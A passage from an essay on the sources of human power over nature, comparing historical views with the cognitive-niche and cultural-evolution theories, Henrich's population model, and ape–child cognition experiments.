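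In a later chapter, Darwin gives the intellect more weight, saying that humans owe their position "mainly" to it. He imagines a tribe in which one clever member invents a better snare and the others copy it out of self-interest, which takes little reasoning. The tribe grows, and a larger tribe is more likely to produce another inventor. This example supports the necessity claim mainly for groups and for a few individuals, because most of the people who benefit from an invention could not have made it.

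Courage and loyalty were harder to explain, because the bravest men often die young and leave fewer children. Darwin suggested that people learn to help others who will help them in return, that they crave praise and fear blame, and that tribes with many loyal members defeat tribes with few. Hale, a historian of science, reads the last idea, selection between groups, as a response to Wallace, who had denied in 1869 that natural selection could explain morality.

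Darwin thought "civilised" nations were displacing others mainly through their arts, and he counted this as evidence for the intellect because he called the arts its products. But a nation may have copied its arts from neighbours or inherited them from ancestors no cleverer than anyone else's. Darwin himself guessed that farming began by accident, when seeds from a fruit tree fell on a rubbish heap and grew into an unusually good variety. He also denied that progress was normal in human societies, and thought it depended on many favourable conditions occurring together. That is hard to reconcile with the sufficiency claim unless those conditions count as part of the time allowed.

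### Labour and the credit given to the mind

Marx had already placed planning at the centre of human work. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), he writes that a bee's cells would put many architects to shame, but that even the worst architect, unlike the best bee, builds the structure in imagination first. The result of the labourer's work therefore exists as an idea before the work begins, and the labourer must keep attention and will fixed on that idea throughout.

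This is close to what Carlsmith means by intentional control. It distinguishes humans from beavers and microbes by how they change the environment, regardless of how much they change it. For Marx, though, the plan is only part of labour. A labourer also needs materials and instruments, which usually contain the work of earlier generations, and by changing the world people also change themselves and develop dormant powers. An architect can imagine a finished house, but Marx's contrast fits cities less well, since nobody imagined London before people built it.

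Friedrich Engels turned labour into a cause of human evolution. In an unfinished essay of 1876, *The Part Played by Labour in the Transition from Ape to Man*, he set out this order:

1. Apes that climbed trees already used their hands and feet differently. On level ground they began to walk upright, which Engels called the decisive step.
2. Upright walking freed the hand, and generations of work made it more skilful.
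3. Work brought people together and gave them "something to say to one another", so speech developed.
4. Labour, and then speech, stimulated the growth of the brain.
5. The better brain improved labour and speech in turn.

The early steps of Engels's argument revive the view of Anaxagoras and draw on Darwin's account. Fossils have since supported Engels on the most important point by showing that upright walking came long before large brains. He was partly wrong about the mechanism, because he thought children inherit the dexterity their parents acquire through practice. They do not, but selection could produce a similar result by favouring people born with better hands. An editor's note to the essay also corrects his belief that labour improved with each generation, because stone tools sometimes stayed the same for hundreds of generations.

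Even a correct sequence would not show that the hand mattered more than the brain. The first step towards a result may be necessary even if later steps contribute most of it. Many upright apes might have lived without changing much around them.

Engels also tried to explain why philosophers had credited the mind with human power. He argued that as societies grew, some people planned work that others carried out. Law, politics, art and religion looked like products of thought alone, and manual work seemed modest beside them. People then came to explain their actions by their thoughts instead of their needs. The observation is shrewd, but it explains only how philosophers might have come to overrate the mind, and they could still have been right. Engels wrote that only humans impress their will on nature, through planned action towards ends known in advance. He attributed this difference to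 labour, but labour of that kind already includes thought.

### The changes nobody wanted

Engels warned his readers not to be too proud of conquering nature, because each victory "takes its revenge on us". The first effects are what people expected, but later effects may cancel them. Farmers in Mesopotamia and Greece cleared forests to get fields and ended up with dry, ruined land. People in the Italian Alps cut down pine forests without realising they were damaging their dairy industry and drying up their springs. Spanish planters in Cuba burned forests for the ash, which fertilised one generation of profitable coffee trees, and then tropical rain washed the soil off the slopes.

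Engels was wrong that potatoes cause scrofula, a disease of the neck glands, but the pattern doesn't depend on that example. He expected science to reveal more of the remote effects of production, but he thought knowledge would not be enough to control them. The Cuban planters, for example, had no reason to care about soil they would not be farming in thirty years. He concluded that control required a different economic system. A less radical reader could accept the point about incentives and propose laws or different forms of ownership instead.

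The American diplomat George Perkins Marsh had studied such damage at length in *Man and Nature* (1864). Lowenthal (2000), in *Nature and morality from George Perkins Marsh to the millennium*, calls it the first comprehensive study of human effects on the environment. Geographers of the time tended to explain peoples by the land they lived on. Marsh disagreed. Clark and Foster (2002), in *George Perkins Marsh and the Transformation of Earth*, report him as saying that these geographers thought the Earth made man, whereas "man in fact made the earth".

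Marsh argued that human effects on nature differ from those of wild animals in kind, not only in degree. Both the backwoodsman and the beaver fell trees, but the beaver wants bark or a dam now. The backwoodsman, like Marx's architect, has a plan, and he may be making room for olives that only the next generation will pick.

Marsh wrote that people's deliberate changes to plants and animals, though vast, were "insignificant in comparison with the contingent and unsought results". Forest soil, for example, stores water. When people remove the trees, the soil dries out, rain runs off in floods, and the floods carry down earth and rubble that clog the rivers below. He thought this had left land in parts of Asia Minor, North Africa, Greece and the Alps nearly as desolate as the Moon.

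Marsh thought people could also repair some damage, and listed dykes, drained lakes, wells in the Sahara and planted dunes, but he considered these successes small compared with the losses. He thought restoring whole regions would take money, machinery, better knowledge and political change. If he was right, people's power to alter a landscape grew much faster than their power to choose its condition. A society's total effect on its environment would then be a misleading measure of its intentional control, because the effect can grow while control declines.

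Marsh exaggerated the contrast with animals. He knew of no evidence that wild animals had ever permanently changed the Earth's surface, but photosynthetic microbes changed the whole atmosphere. His argument about foresight is better. It implies that the mind is responsible for damage as well as success, because people could plan well enough to clear a forest but could not yet predict the effects.

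### Toolmakers and a geological force

The French philosopher Henri Bergson agreed with Engels that making things came before abstract thought, but he treated making as the original form of intelligence. In *Creative Evolution* (1907), he suggested that if we judged prehistory honestly, we would call our species *Homo faber*, man the maker, instead of *Homo sapiens*. He defined intelligence as the faculty of making artificial objects, "especially tools to make tools", and of varying them indefinitely.

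Bergson argued that other animals also have tools, but that most of these are parts of their bodies, which they use by instinct. Such a tool works at once, repairs itself and often does its job superbly, but it can't change unless the species does. A manufactured tool is clumsy and takes effort, but it can have any shape and serve any purpose. This extends Wallace's argument about clothing and fur. Bergson added that each tool creates new needs that require further tools.

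He also thought that the advantage of intelligence "only appears at a late stage", when people start building machines that make machines. Before then, an observer could hardly have guessed whether instinct or intelligence would win more control over nature. This partly answers Wallace's puzzle, because an ability can exist long before its products accumulate enough to matter. It also counts against the simple claim that power scales with intelligence, since the same intelligence yields little power early on and a great deal later.

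If intelligence simply is the ability to make and vary tools, as Bergson defined it, then the claim that reshaping the planet with tools requires intelligence is true almost by definition. Bergson also attributed the split between instinct and intelligence to a limited force within life that had to choose between them. Darwin's theory includes no such force, and Bergson's comparison of tools does not depend on it.

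In *The Biosphere and the Noosphere* (1945), the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky described humanity as a whole as "a mighty geological force". He thought that its strength came from its brain rather than its physical mass. The figures that Elhacham and colleagues later published fit this contrast, since the things humans have built far outweigh humans themselves.

Vernadsky called the resulting state of the planet the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind. He saw it as a material continuation of the biosphere, as the Environment & Society Portal explains, and not as a realm of spirit. He hoped people would use work and thought to rebuild the biosphere in the interests of a freely thinking humanity, provided they did not use the same powers to destroy themselves.

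Vernadsky also wrote that humanity was approaching this new state "without our noticing it". A change that nobody notices is hardly a work of thought in Marx's sense. Vernadsky may be right that the brain gives humanity its geological strength, because every mine and furnace depends on somebody's reasoning, but their combined effect may still be as unplanned as the deserts Marsh described.

### Explanation, cooperation and inheritance

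Three recent authors each name a different factor as the main source of human power. The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), credits the human ability to create explanations. For him, a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to explain. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons well because changing the details would ruin the prediction, whereas a myth that explains them by a goddess's grief would work just as well if she were angry instead. Deutsch points out that a winter night in primeval Oxfordshire could kill an unprotected person in hours. Humans live there because knowledge has made it habitable.

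Deutsch's larger claim is that any physical change the laws of physics allow can be achieved with the right knowledge. If a change were impossible however much anyone knew, he argues, that impossibility would be a regularity in nature and so would itself reflect a law. He also thinks that humans are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Other beings might think faster or remember more, but none could understand things forever beyond human reach. If he is right, the scaling claim has a ceiling on the kinds of understanding that are possible, though not on speed.

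The hardest objection to Deutsch is that the argument from physical law supports the claim that the right knowledge would be enough, but not the claim that people can find it. Whether they can depends on human minds being universal. Success so far cannot establish that, because people might not recognise that there are explanations they are unable to think of. Even if Deutsch is right that people can find the knowledge in principle, doing so may take a million years. He accepts that most societies changed very slowly, and he blames traditions that suppressed criticism. He suggests that people in those societies used their creativity to learn existing customs accurately, which is itself difficult. This is another answer to Wallace's puzzle, and it implies that creativity has little effect without a culture that tolerates criticism.

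The historian Yuval Noah Harari attributes human power mainly to cooperation. In *Sapiens* (2014), he argues that ants and bees cooperate in large numbers but rigidly, while wolves and chimpanzees cooperate flexibly but only with a few others they know well. Only humans cooperate both flexibly and in large numbers, he argues, because strangers can work together when they share a belief in things such as nations, money and companies, which exist only because people believe in them. In *Homo Deus* (2016), Harari adds that intelligence and toolmaking mattered too, but that without mass cooperation humans would still be making stone tools and could not have split the atom.

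Harari's explanation of human power may be a version of the explanation from intelligence rather than a rival to it. People need language and imagination to share a belief in a company, and Harari traces the growth in human power to new ways of thinking and communicating that appeared about 70,000 years ago. People, unlike bees, can also revise their social order by discussing it. Harari could answer that human power grew with the scale of cooperation, which increased enormously while individual intelligence stayed much the same.

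Cooperation helps explain armies and trade, but it explains technique less well, as in Xunzi's story of the united crowd and the ox. The Roman Empire organised tens of millions of people under common laws and money, yet its engineers could not have built a steam locomotive, because they lacked knowledge that took many more centuries to gather.

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord grants that intelligence, creativity and language set humans apart. But he writes that humanity is exceptional as a whole, and that a single human alone in the wilderness would not be. People cooperated within their bands and also across time, by learning from their ancestors, adding small improvements and teaching their children. If each generation had to start again, people could not make even a crude iron shovel. Ord thinks this process eventually gave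 humanity enough power to destroy itself, before it had the wisdom to use that power safely.

"Inheritance" may be a better word than "cooperation" for what passes between generations. People who cooperate can bargain, correct each other and change their plans, which the dead cannot do, and most toolmakers were trying to feed their families, not help distant heirs. "Inheritance" also leaves open how much anyone had to understand, since a child can copy a good technique without knowing why it works. Ord's account is compatible with generations of either brilliant inventors or careful imitators who were occasionally lucky.

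Another difficulty is that Ord treats humanity as a single agent. He compares it to an adolescent whose strength has outgrown its judgement, but an adolescent can decide alone to stop, while billions of people burning coal need to build institutions to make that decision together. Humanity already has immense power in Vernadsky's geological sense, but much of that power, in Carlsmith's narrower sense, belongs to particular governments, companies and people, whose plans often conflict.

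## Evolutionary theories: individual problem-solving or inherited culture

Ord's account of small improvements handed down to children fits either generations of inventors or generations of careful imitators, and evolutionary theorists have defended both readings. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore, and later Steven Pinker, argue that humans live by working out causes and effects and improvising solutions. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, argue that humans live chiefly by learning local knowledge that no individual could have worked out.

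### The cognitive niche

Tooby and DeVore introduced the term "cognitive niche" in 1987, and Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, set out the theory at length. The theory begins with how animals get food. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would do better to keep it. Prey therefore evolve speed, stealth or armour, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve greater speed, or livers that break down the poisons. Over many generations, each improvement on one side favours an improvement on the other.

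Humans can overcome another species' defences within a lifetime. A hunter who understands how an animal flees can set a trap in its path, and a cook who finds that soaking a plant removes its poison can eat the plant that week. The prey and the plant can respond only by evolving. Wallace made a similar point about humans making coats instead of evolving fur, but Pinker applies it to species that evolve defences.

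Pinker's best example is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon catching armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its mouth. They burn old termite nest there, because it smokes heavily, and seal the other entrances when smoke comes out. Then they listen at the ground for movement and dig. Once, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo.

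Pinker argues that this sort of reasoning evolved together with language and cooperation, because each made the others more useful. Language lets people learn from others' trial and error instead of repeating it. Knowledge is also unusually good to trade because the giver keeps it. A woman who teaches someone to fish can still fish herself. Favours like this, which help the receiver a lot at little loss to the giver, encourage people to cooperate. Cooperation in turn makes talking worthwhile, since nobody gains by informing an enemy.

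Pinker suggests that human ancestors took this path because they already had grasping hands, walked upright, ate some meat and lived in groups. Hands and upright walking came before large brains, as Engels had guessed, so an ancestor who could imagine a slightly better tool could already make it. Pinker concedes it may be impossible to say precisely why this happened to one lineage, because there is only one human species to study.

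### Pinker's answer to Wallace

Wallace could not see why natural selection would give hunter-gatherers a brain capable of geometry. Pinker first replies that they had considerable use for intelligence, and the armadillo hunt supports him. But this explains only why they needed large brains, not why those brains can also produce geometrical proofs, which hunting armadillos does not require.

Pinker therefore adds an ability he calls metaphorical abstraction, which lets people reuse concepts of space and force for other subjects. In English, a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, an inheritance goes to Fred, and a light goes from green to red. If the messenger has gone to Istanbul, he is there now and was not there before, and the same inference applies to Fred's ownership of the money and the light's color. People also use force as a model for causes in general. If Rose forced a door open,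 it would otherwise have stayed shut, and if she forced Sadie to leave, Sadie would otherwise have stayed. He regards values that change and the causes that change them as the basic elements of scientific thinking.

These phrases might be old metaphors that speakers now repeat without thinking about space. Pinker responds by citing children's mistakes, such as a request for some reading "behind the dinner", a phrase no adult had taught the child. He also cites experiments in which a spatial task interfered with people's thinking about time.

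He adds that people do not reason abstractly as readily as Wallace supposed. In most times and places, they have had exact number concepts only for one and two, and "many" for everything larger. Their intuitive physics resembles a medieval theory, not Newton's. They have to retrain these intuitions to do science, and set aside loyalty and deference to run a university.

This explains how people could do science without having evolved to do it. It does not explain why physics arrived so late, which depended on other causes, such as the development of numerals, schools and habits of criticism. Pinker calls such developments history, and he thinks it unnecessary to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how the mind evolved.

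### The cultural niche

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they deny that this is enough to explain human success. They think nobody is clever enough to acquire on their own the information needed to survive in even one habitat.

The bows of the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic are an example. A hunter on land had to shoot caribou from a distance, which takes a powerful bow. In many parts of the world, people made long bows from dense, springy wood, but these Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler. They made short bows instead, which bend more sharply and break more easily. To prevent breakage, they made the bows thin from front to back and wide near the centre. They curved the ends away from the archer to store more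 energy. Wood resists squeezing better than stretching, so they lashed a web of sinew along the side that stretches. People elsewhere glued the sinew on, but glue probably would not have held in the cold and damp.

A hunter with such a bow would still freeze without tailored caribou-skin clothes, a well-designed snow house and a lamp that burns seal fat. Boyd and colleagues argue that a reader stranded there in November could not work all this out in time. They also cite stranded European explorers and isolated populations that lost useful tools.

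Supporters of the inherited-culture view argue that people often do not understand the techniques they depend on. In parts of Fiji, taboos stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating the fish most likely to poison them, but the women give quite different reasons for these taboos. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes cooks in the Americas who add wood ash to maize. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents the disease pellagra, but cooks told interviewers that adding it was just their custom. These cases are good evidence about the people who use a practice now, but weaker evidence about how it began. An early cook may have noticed that ash kept people healthy, and later cooks may have kept the recipe and forgotten the reason.

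Boyd and colleagues also find a gap in the cognitive niche theory's account of social learning. Its defenders hold that copying spreads the effort of a discovery over everyone who uses it, but evolutionary models show that easy copying alone does not make a population more adaptable. Suppose a good technique is worth 10 units and working it out takes effort worth 3, so people who learn for themselves gain 7. The first imitators copy them with almost no effort and gain nearly 10, so natural selection favours imitation. As imitators multiply, they increasingly copy other imitators, and fewer people check whether the technique still works. When the climate changes or the group moves, many imitators are left with outdated techniques. Imitation keeps spreading until imitators also gain only 7 on average, and everyone is then as well off as in a population that never copies.

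Copying must therefore also help a population produce better techniques, and Boyd and colleagues describe several ways it can. People can trust their own observations when these are clear and copy others when they are not. They can start with a decent bow and adjust it, which is much easier than designing one from nothing. They can also copy whoever is most successful. A boy whose uncle's bow shoots farther than his own may copy its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited, although only the plaiting matters. If he combines that plaiting with a better bow shape from a neighbouring camp, he may make the best bow yet without inventing anything.

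The Greenland kayak keel came from both invention and copying. Hunters in West Greenland could not aim a gun before their kayaks veered off course. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which did not help. He then fastened a half-submerged board to the stern, like a ship's rudder, but it was noisy and the fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters made clumsy copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden boards worked, and over the next 50 years hunters developed them into the modern keel. Reimer understood the problem and tested solutions, as Pinker would expect. But the decisive improvement, putting the board underwater, was an accident, and it spread because young men imitated a man they admired.

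### Where the theories agree

Pinker includes learning from others in his theory, so evidence that nobody could reinvent Inuit life alone does not refute it. Boyd and colleagues write that flexible cognition "is important too". Both sides think humans can live in the Arctic mainly because of technology such as parkas and harpoons, and that genetic adaptation plays a small part. Both theories also predict that humans have large brains and long childhoods. Pinker cites data showing that men in hunter-gatherer societies eat more than they produce until they are 18, and produce the most at 32. These data show that hunting takes years to master, but they don't show how much young hunters learn by reasoning, practising or copying.

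The two theories differ on how much people need to understand and on which mental abilities set humans apart. Boyd and colleagues point out that chimpanzees solve problems that monkeys cannot, and that monkeys are far smarter than opossums, yet none of these animals lives in nearly as many habitats as humans. They see a much sharper break between humans and other animals in the capacity for cultural learning. Their comparison of animal species' habitats, like Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice, counts against the simplest version of the scaling claim.

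### A model of copying and population size

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model to explain how a population could lose useful skills even if its members were as clever as anyone else. He had Tasmania in mind, but the model applies to any skill that people learn from each other.

Imagine N people who make nets with varying skill. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most of them fall short, but a few do better, through luck or experiment. Let *a* be the most common loss of skill in copying, and let *b* measure how widely the results vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its average lies 0.577*b* above its peak, so the average loss is slightly smaller than the most common loss. The change in average skill then follows in three steps:

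1. The best of N people is expected to be *b* ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm.
2. Learners who copy this person lose *a* − 0.577*b* on average.
3. Average skill therefore changes by *b* ln N − (*a* − 0.577*b*), which equals −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln N).

Skill grows only if this number is above zero, which happens when N is greater than e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577). For a hard skill with *a* = 7 and *b* = 1, the threshold is about 616 people. Only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the person they copied. A population of 400 usually produces nobody that good, so its average skill falls. A population of 4,000 usually produces several, and the next generation can copy the best of them.

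| Most common loss (*a*), with *b* = 1 | Change per generation, N = 400 | Change per generation, N = 4,000 | Threshold population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.43 | +1.87 | about 616 |
| 6.3 | +0.27 | +2.57 | about 306 |

In the second row, people learn slightly better. This reduces the loss by a tenth, which halves the threshold, so the same 400 people now gain skill instead of losing it. A small improvement in learning can therefore make up for a much smaller population. With *b* = 1, lowering *a* by 2.3 has the same effect as multiplying the population by ten.

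Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities and uses the model to show that their technology can still differ. But *a* depends on the learners as well as the skill. A species that is better at working out what an expert is doing, and why, would have a lower *a*. The equation is therefore compatible with both theories. It also supports a version of the scaling claim for groups, since a cleverer population of the same size would keep harder skills.

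However, better learning does not always help, because the threshold depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If learners halve their typical loss but also become half as varied, they need just as many people as before. A population of perfect copyists would never lose a skill, but it would never improve one either, because progress in the model depends on some people doing things differently, whether deliberately or by accident.

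The model also predicts that skills with a high ratio of *a* to *b* disappear first. Making a fine bone tool is hard to learn and has a high ratio, whereas making a simple club has a low one. A shrinking population may therefore lose the skill of making bone tools while it keeps improving its clubs. The loss stops once people have fallen back on techniques easy enough for a group of their size to maintain.

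### Objections to the model and replies

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that real people do not all copy the best performer. They cite studies of small societies in which children learn mostly from their parents. They report that population size does not matter if people copy only their parents or only the majority, and matters only within a certain range if people copy at random.

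Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that assuming everyone finds the best teacher makes Henrich's conclusion harder to reach, since skill that declines even then will decline more easily when people learn from worse teachers. This is a good defence of the model as an explanation of loss, but it fails for growth. Vaesen (2012) had already argued in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* that, when the model is used to explain growth, perfect choice of teachers makes progress look easier than it is.

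Henrich and colleagues also point out that the 2004 paper had considered learning from parents. If learners copy the best performer only a proportion *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole expression is multiplied by *p*. Skill then changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same unless *p* is zero. However, the formula assumes that children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents, and this weakens the reply. If they instead lose as much as when they copy an expert, and the spread of skills stays the same, then with *p* at one half the threshold in the example rises from 616 to about 380,000.

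A more realistic arrangement, in which children learn from their parents first and then switch to someone better if they can find one, avoids much of this problem. Henrich and colleagues cite evidence that people in small societies do this, especially for skills that vary a lot. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. In other models with this two-stage learning, population size still matters. Vaesen and colleagues accept the first stage but doubt that learners everywhere choose their later teachers by success.

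The choice of a Gumbel distribution matters less. Vaesen replaced it with the more familiar normal distribution and found that Henrich's result still held, but more weakly, since a larger fall in population was needed to explain a given loss. Critics also dispute the meaning of "complexity", which Henrich equates with being hard to copy. Other researchers count a tool's parts or the ways the parts depend on each other, and *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014) points out that models differ considerably in how they define complexity. Henrich's equation concerns skill, so the dispute affects how researchers test it more than whether it is valid.

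A better objection from Vaesen and colleagues is that a shrinking group can train its net-makers for longer, or accept a catch of 90 fish instead of 100 because it has fewer people to feed. Longer training lowers *a*, so the equation allows for it, but Henrich's account of decline leaves it out. The model also keeps N fixed, and *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* (2017) objects that inventions such as farming and medicine change population size. That omission probably makes the model understate growth, because population and technique can rise together if better techniques feed more people and more people produce better techniques.

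The hardest part to test is N, the number of people who learn from each other, which may be far larger than a village or smaller than a nation. Henrich and colleagues use this definition to dismiss studies that found no relationship between tools and census figures. They are right about the definition, but a theory is difficult to refute if every failed prediction can be attributed to a wrong count. The evidence so far is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the predicted effect among farmers and herders. In surveys of hunter-gatherers reviewed in *Expanding the causal menu* (2024), however, risk predicted toolkits better than population density did. Small groups improved the most in a paper-plane experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay,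 De Kleine and colleagues, 2019).

### The collective brain

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, extend the idea behind the model to invention in general. They describe a population as a collective brain, a single problem-solving system whose output depends on its size, its connections and how faithfully its members learn from each other. They add that output also depends on how varied the members' knowledge and ways of thinking are, because most inventions combine existing ideas. The same person will therefore seem more creative in a large and varied network than in a small one. They cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940, in which people with the same surname produced more patents when they lived in more diverse counties.

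More connection usually helps, but too much can make everyone settle on the same solution too early. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900. Ford's Model T, launched in 1908, beat them on price and range. Petrol cars then improved for decades, and electric cars largely disappeared from American roads for a century.

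Henrich and Muthukrishna criticise what they call the "Great Brain" theory, which attributes inventions to the innate powers of individuals, quoting Pinker as an example. They point out that several people have often made the same discovery at about the same time, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. This is good evidence that the necessary ideas were already in circulation and that no single genius was indispensable. But ability may still have mattered, since millions of other people had access to much the same ideas and did not discover natural selection.

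### The cultural brain hypothesis

If people depend so heavily on what others know, natural selection should favour brains that are good at learning it. According to the cultural brain hypothesis, this is the main reason human brains grew. People with larger brains could acquire, store, organise and pass on more of the knowledge around them. The growing stock of knowledge then made large brains still more useful. Henrich and Muthukrishna attribute the addition of some 56 billion neurons over about two million years to this process. Large brains need a great deal of food and make birth dangerous, so childhood also had to change, growing longer as there was more to learn.

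In a computer simulation by Muthukrishna and others, as Henrich and colleagues describe it, the population begins with hardly any social learning and no tendency to copy the successful. Its members always get a second chance to improve their knowledge by themselves, which should favour independent learners. Even so, the population can evolve to rely heavily on others and to judge better whom to copy. The simulation shows that the feedback is possible under its assumptions, but not whether it happened. Henrich suggests that a change in ecological conditions started the feedback in human ancestors, without any special mutation for language or reason.

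On this hypothesis, hunter-gatherers had large brains because they had so much to learn, as the Inuit bow suggests. This answer to Wallace differs from Pinker's. As in Bergson's account, the gains in power could come much later. Culture can also make individuals better at solving problems without any change in their genes. Someone who has learned fractions can solve problems that an equally gifted person whose only number words are "one", "two" and "many" cannot.

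The choice between intelligence and culture is therefore partly a false one. On this hypothesis, cultural knowledge made the benefits of greater intelligence outweigh its disadvantages, and greater intelligence let people keep and extend that knowledge, so human power depended on both. Learning from others is also part of general intelligence in the broad sense, so evidence for the cultural niche does not refute the group version of the necessity claim. Even Pinker, who gives little weight to the joint evolution of genes and culture, calls it a commonplace that the products of an animal's behaviour help to shape its evolution. The cultural brain hypothesis requires little more than that, provided the products include knowledge.

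The theories still differ on the role of individual intelligence. If the cultural niche theory is right, a large brain uses a lot of energy for little benefit when its owner has nobody to learn from, and some of the most important techniques may have developed without anyone understanding them. Pinker expects understanding to have played a much larger part, because someone in the group usually had to see why a trap or a poison would work before the others could learn to use it.

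## Experiments with apes, children and adults

Researchers cannot ask the inventors of the bow how well they understood it, so they use experiments to test the two theories. They have given children and other animals the same problems, and they have asked chains of adults to improve a device, with each person starting where the previous one left off.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as finding hidden rewards or choosing a tool that works. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze. They reasoned that young children should outperform the apes by about the same amount on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence,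 but only on the social tasks if humans have a special ability to learn from others.

The second prediction did much better. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68% correct and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. Results on some of the individual tasks were less tidy:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
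|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling in a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Tracking a reward as it changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Comparing quantities after an addition | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following a gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
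| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The chimpanzees beat the children on the first three of these tasks, but the children did better when they had to work out a cause before acting, as when a noise revealed the hiding place. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the special human ability may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would fit the explanation from intelligence better, because such an ability is useful for far more than learning from others.

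Much of the social gap also comes from the copying task, which had only three trials. Without it, the children's average lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. Humans gave all the demonstrations, which may have favoured the children, although Herrmann and colleagues report that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no significant difference when apes worked with their own species instead of humans. They also note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, so skill at reading people is evidently not enough to give a species power over its environment.

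The experiment compared chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, with toddlers who had been talking for about a year, so it does not show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well. Herrmann and colleagues think children gain most of their later abilities by taking part in a culture, and that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Their results are compatible with this, but human brains also keep maturing for many years after age two.

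### Practice and the memory of Ayumu

The best-known case of a chimpanzee beating adult humans is a memory test. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed numerals on a touchscreen, covered them with white squares and rewarded anyone who touched the squares in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu got around 80% of trials right, while university students got about 40%.

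The chimpanzee Ayumu had practised for far longer than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) trained two people on a similar task and found that they matched his accuracy, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) reported that students with practice could surpass it. The original students therefore seem to have done worse because they lacked practice. Ayumu's performance is still impressive, but it is not good evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people.

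The same doubt applies to the stick task. None of Herrmann's chimpanzees had seen the test before, but many had probably spent years handling sticks, which few German toddlers have done. Such differences in experience can bias comparisons between species in either direction.

### A box with three stages

Many animals learn from each other, but their skills rarely build up over generations. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) investigated why in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, using a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children.

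The researchers gave the box to four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, for 30 hours each. One chimpanzee reached the third stage, and four more reached the second. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. The children were three or four years old and had only two and a half hours, yet 15 of the 35 reached the third stage. In four further groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to solve the whole box, but the others did not perform much better.

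The children treated the box as a shared activity. Dean and colleagues counted 23 cases of teaching, all including spoken advice such as "push that button there", and 215 times when a child gave away a sticker. They saw no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily give away food. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received teaching or gifts or had mostly copied what they saw, while seven of the eight who solved nothing had no such support. The researchers found little evidence for several other explanations, including that theft discouraged the chimpanzees, that dominant animals monopolised the box, or that the animals were content with carrot.

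These correlations do not show that the help was necessary. A keen child who spends a long time at the box has more chances both to solve it and to receive advice. Dean and colleagues considered a hidden common cause improbable, partly because teaching and gifts came from other children, but time at the box could still affect both a child's success and the help received. In a later experiment, children worked on the box alone, and some of them also reached the last stage. *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning* (2020) therefore concludes that the box can show step-by-step improvement, but not the making of something that one person could not make alone.

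If a child alone can solve the box quickly and most chimpanzees cannot solve it in 30 hours, then at least part of the difference lies in individual problem-solving, and teaching mainly speeds up learning. The primatologist Victoria Horner told Discover, in *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, that cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species if it exists, but that the data did not show it was totally absent in chimpanzees.

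### Chimpanzees and bumblebees that learned what they had not invented

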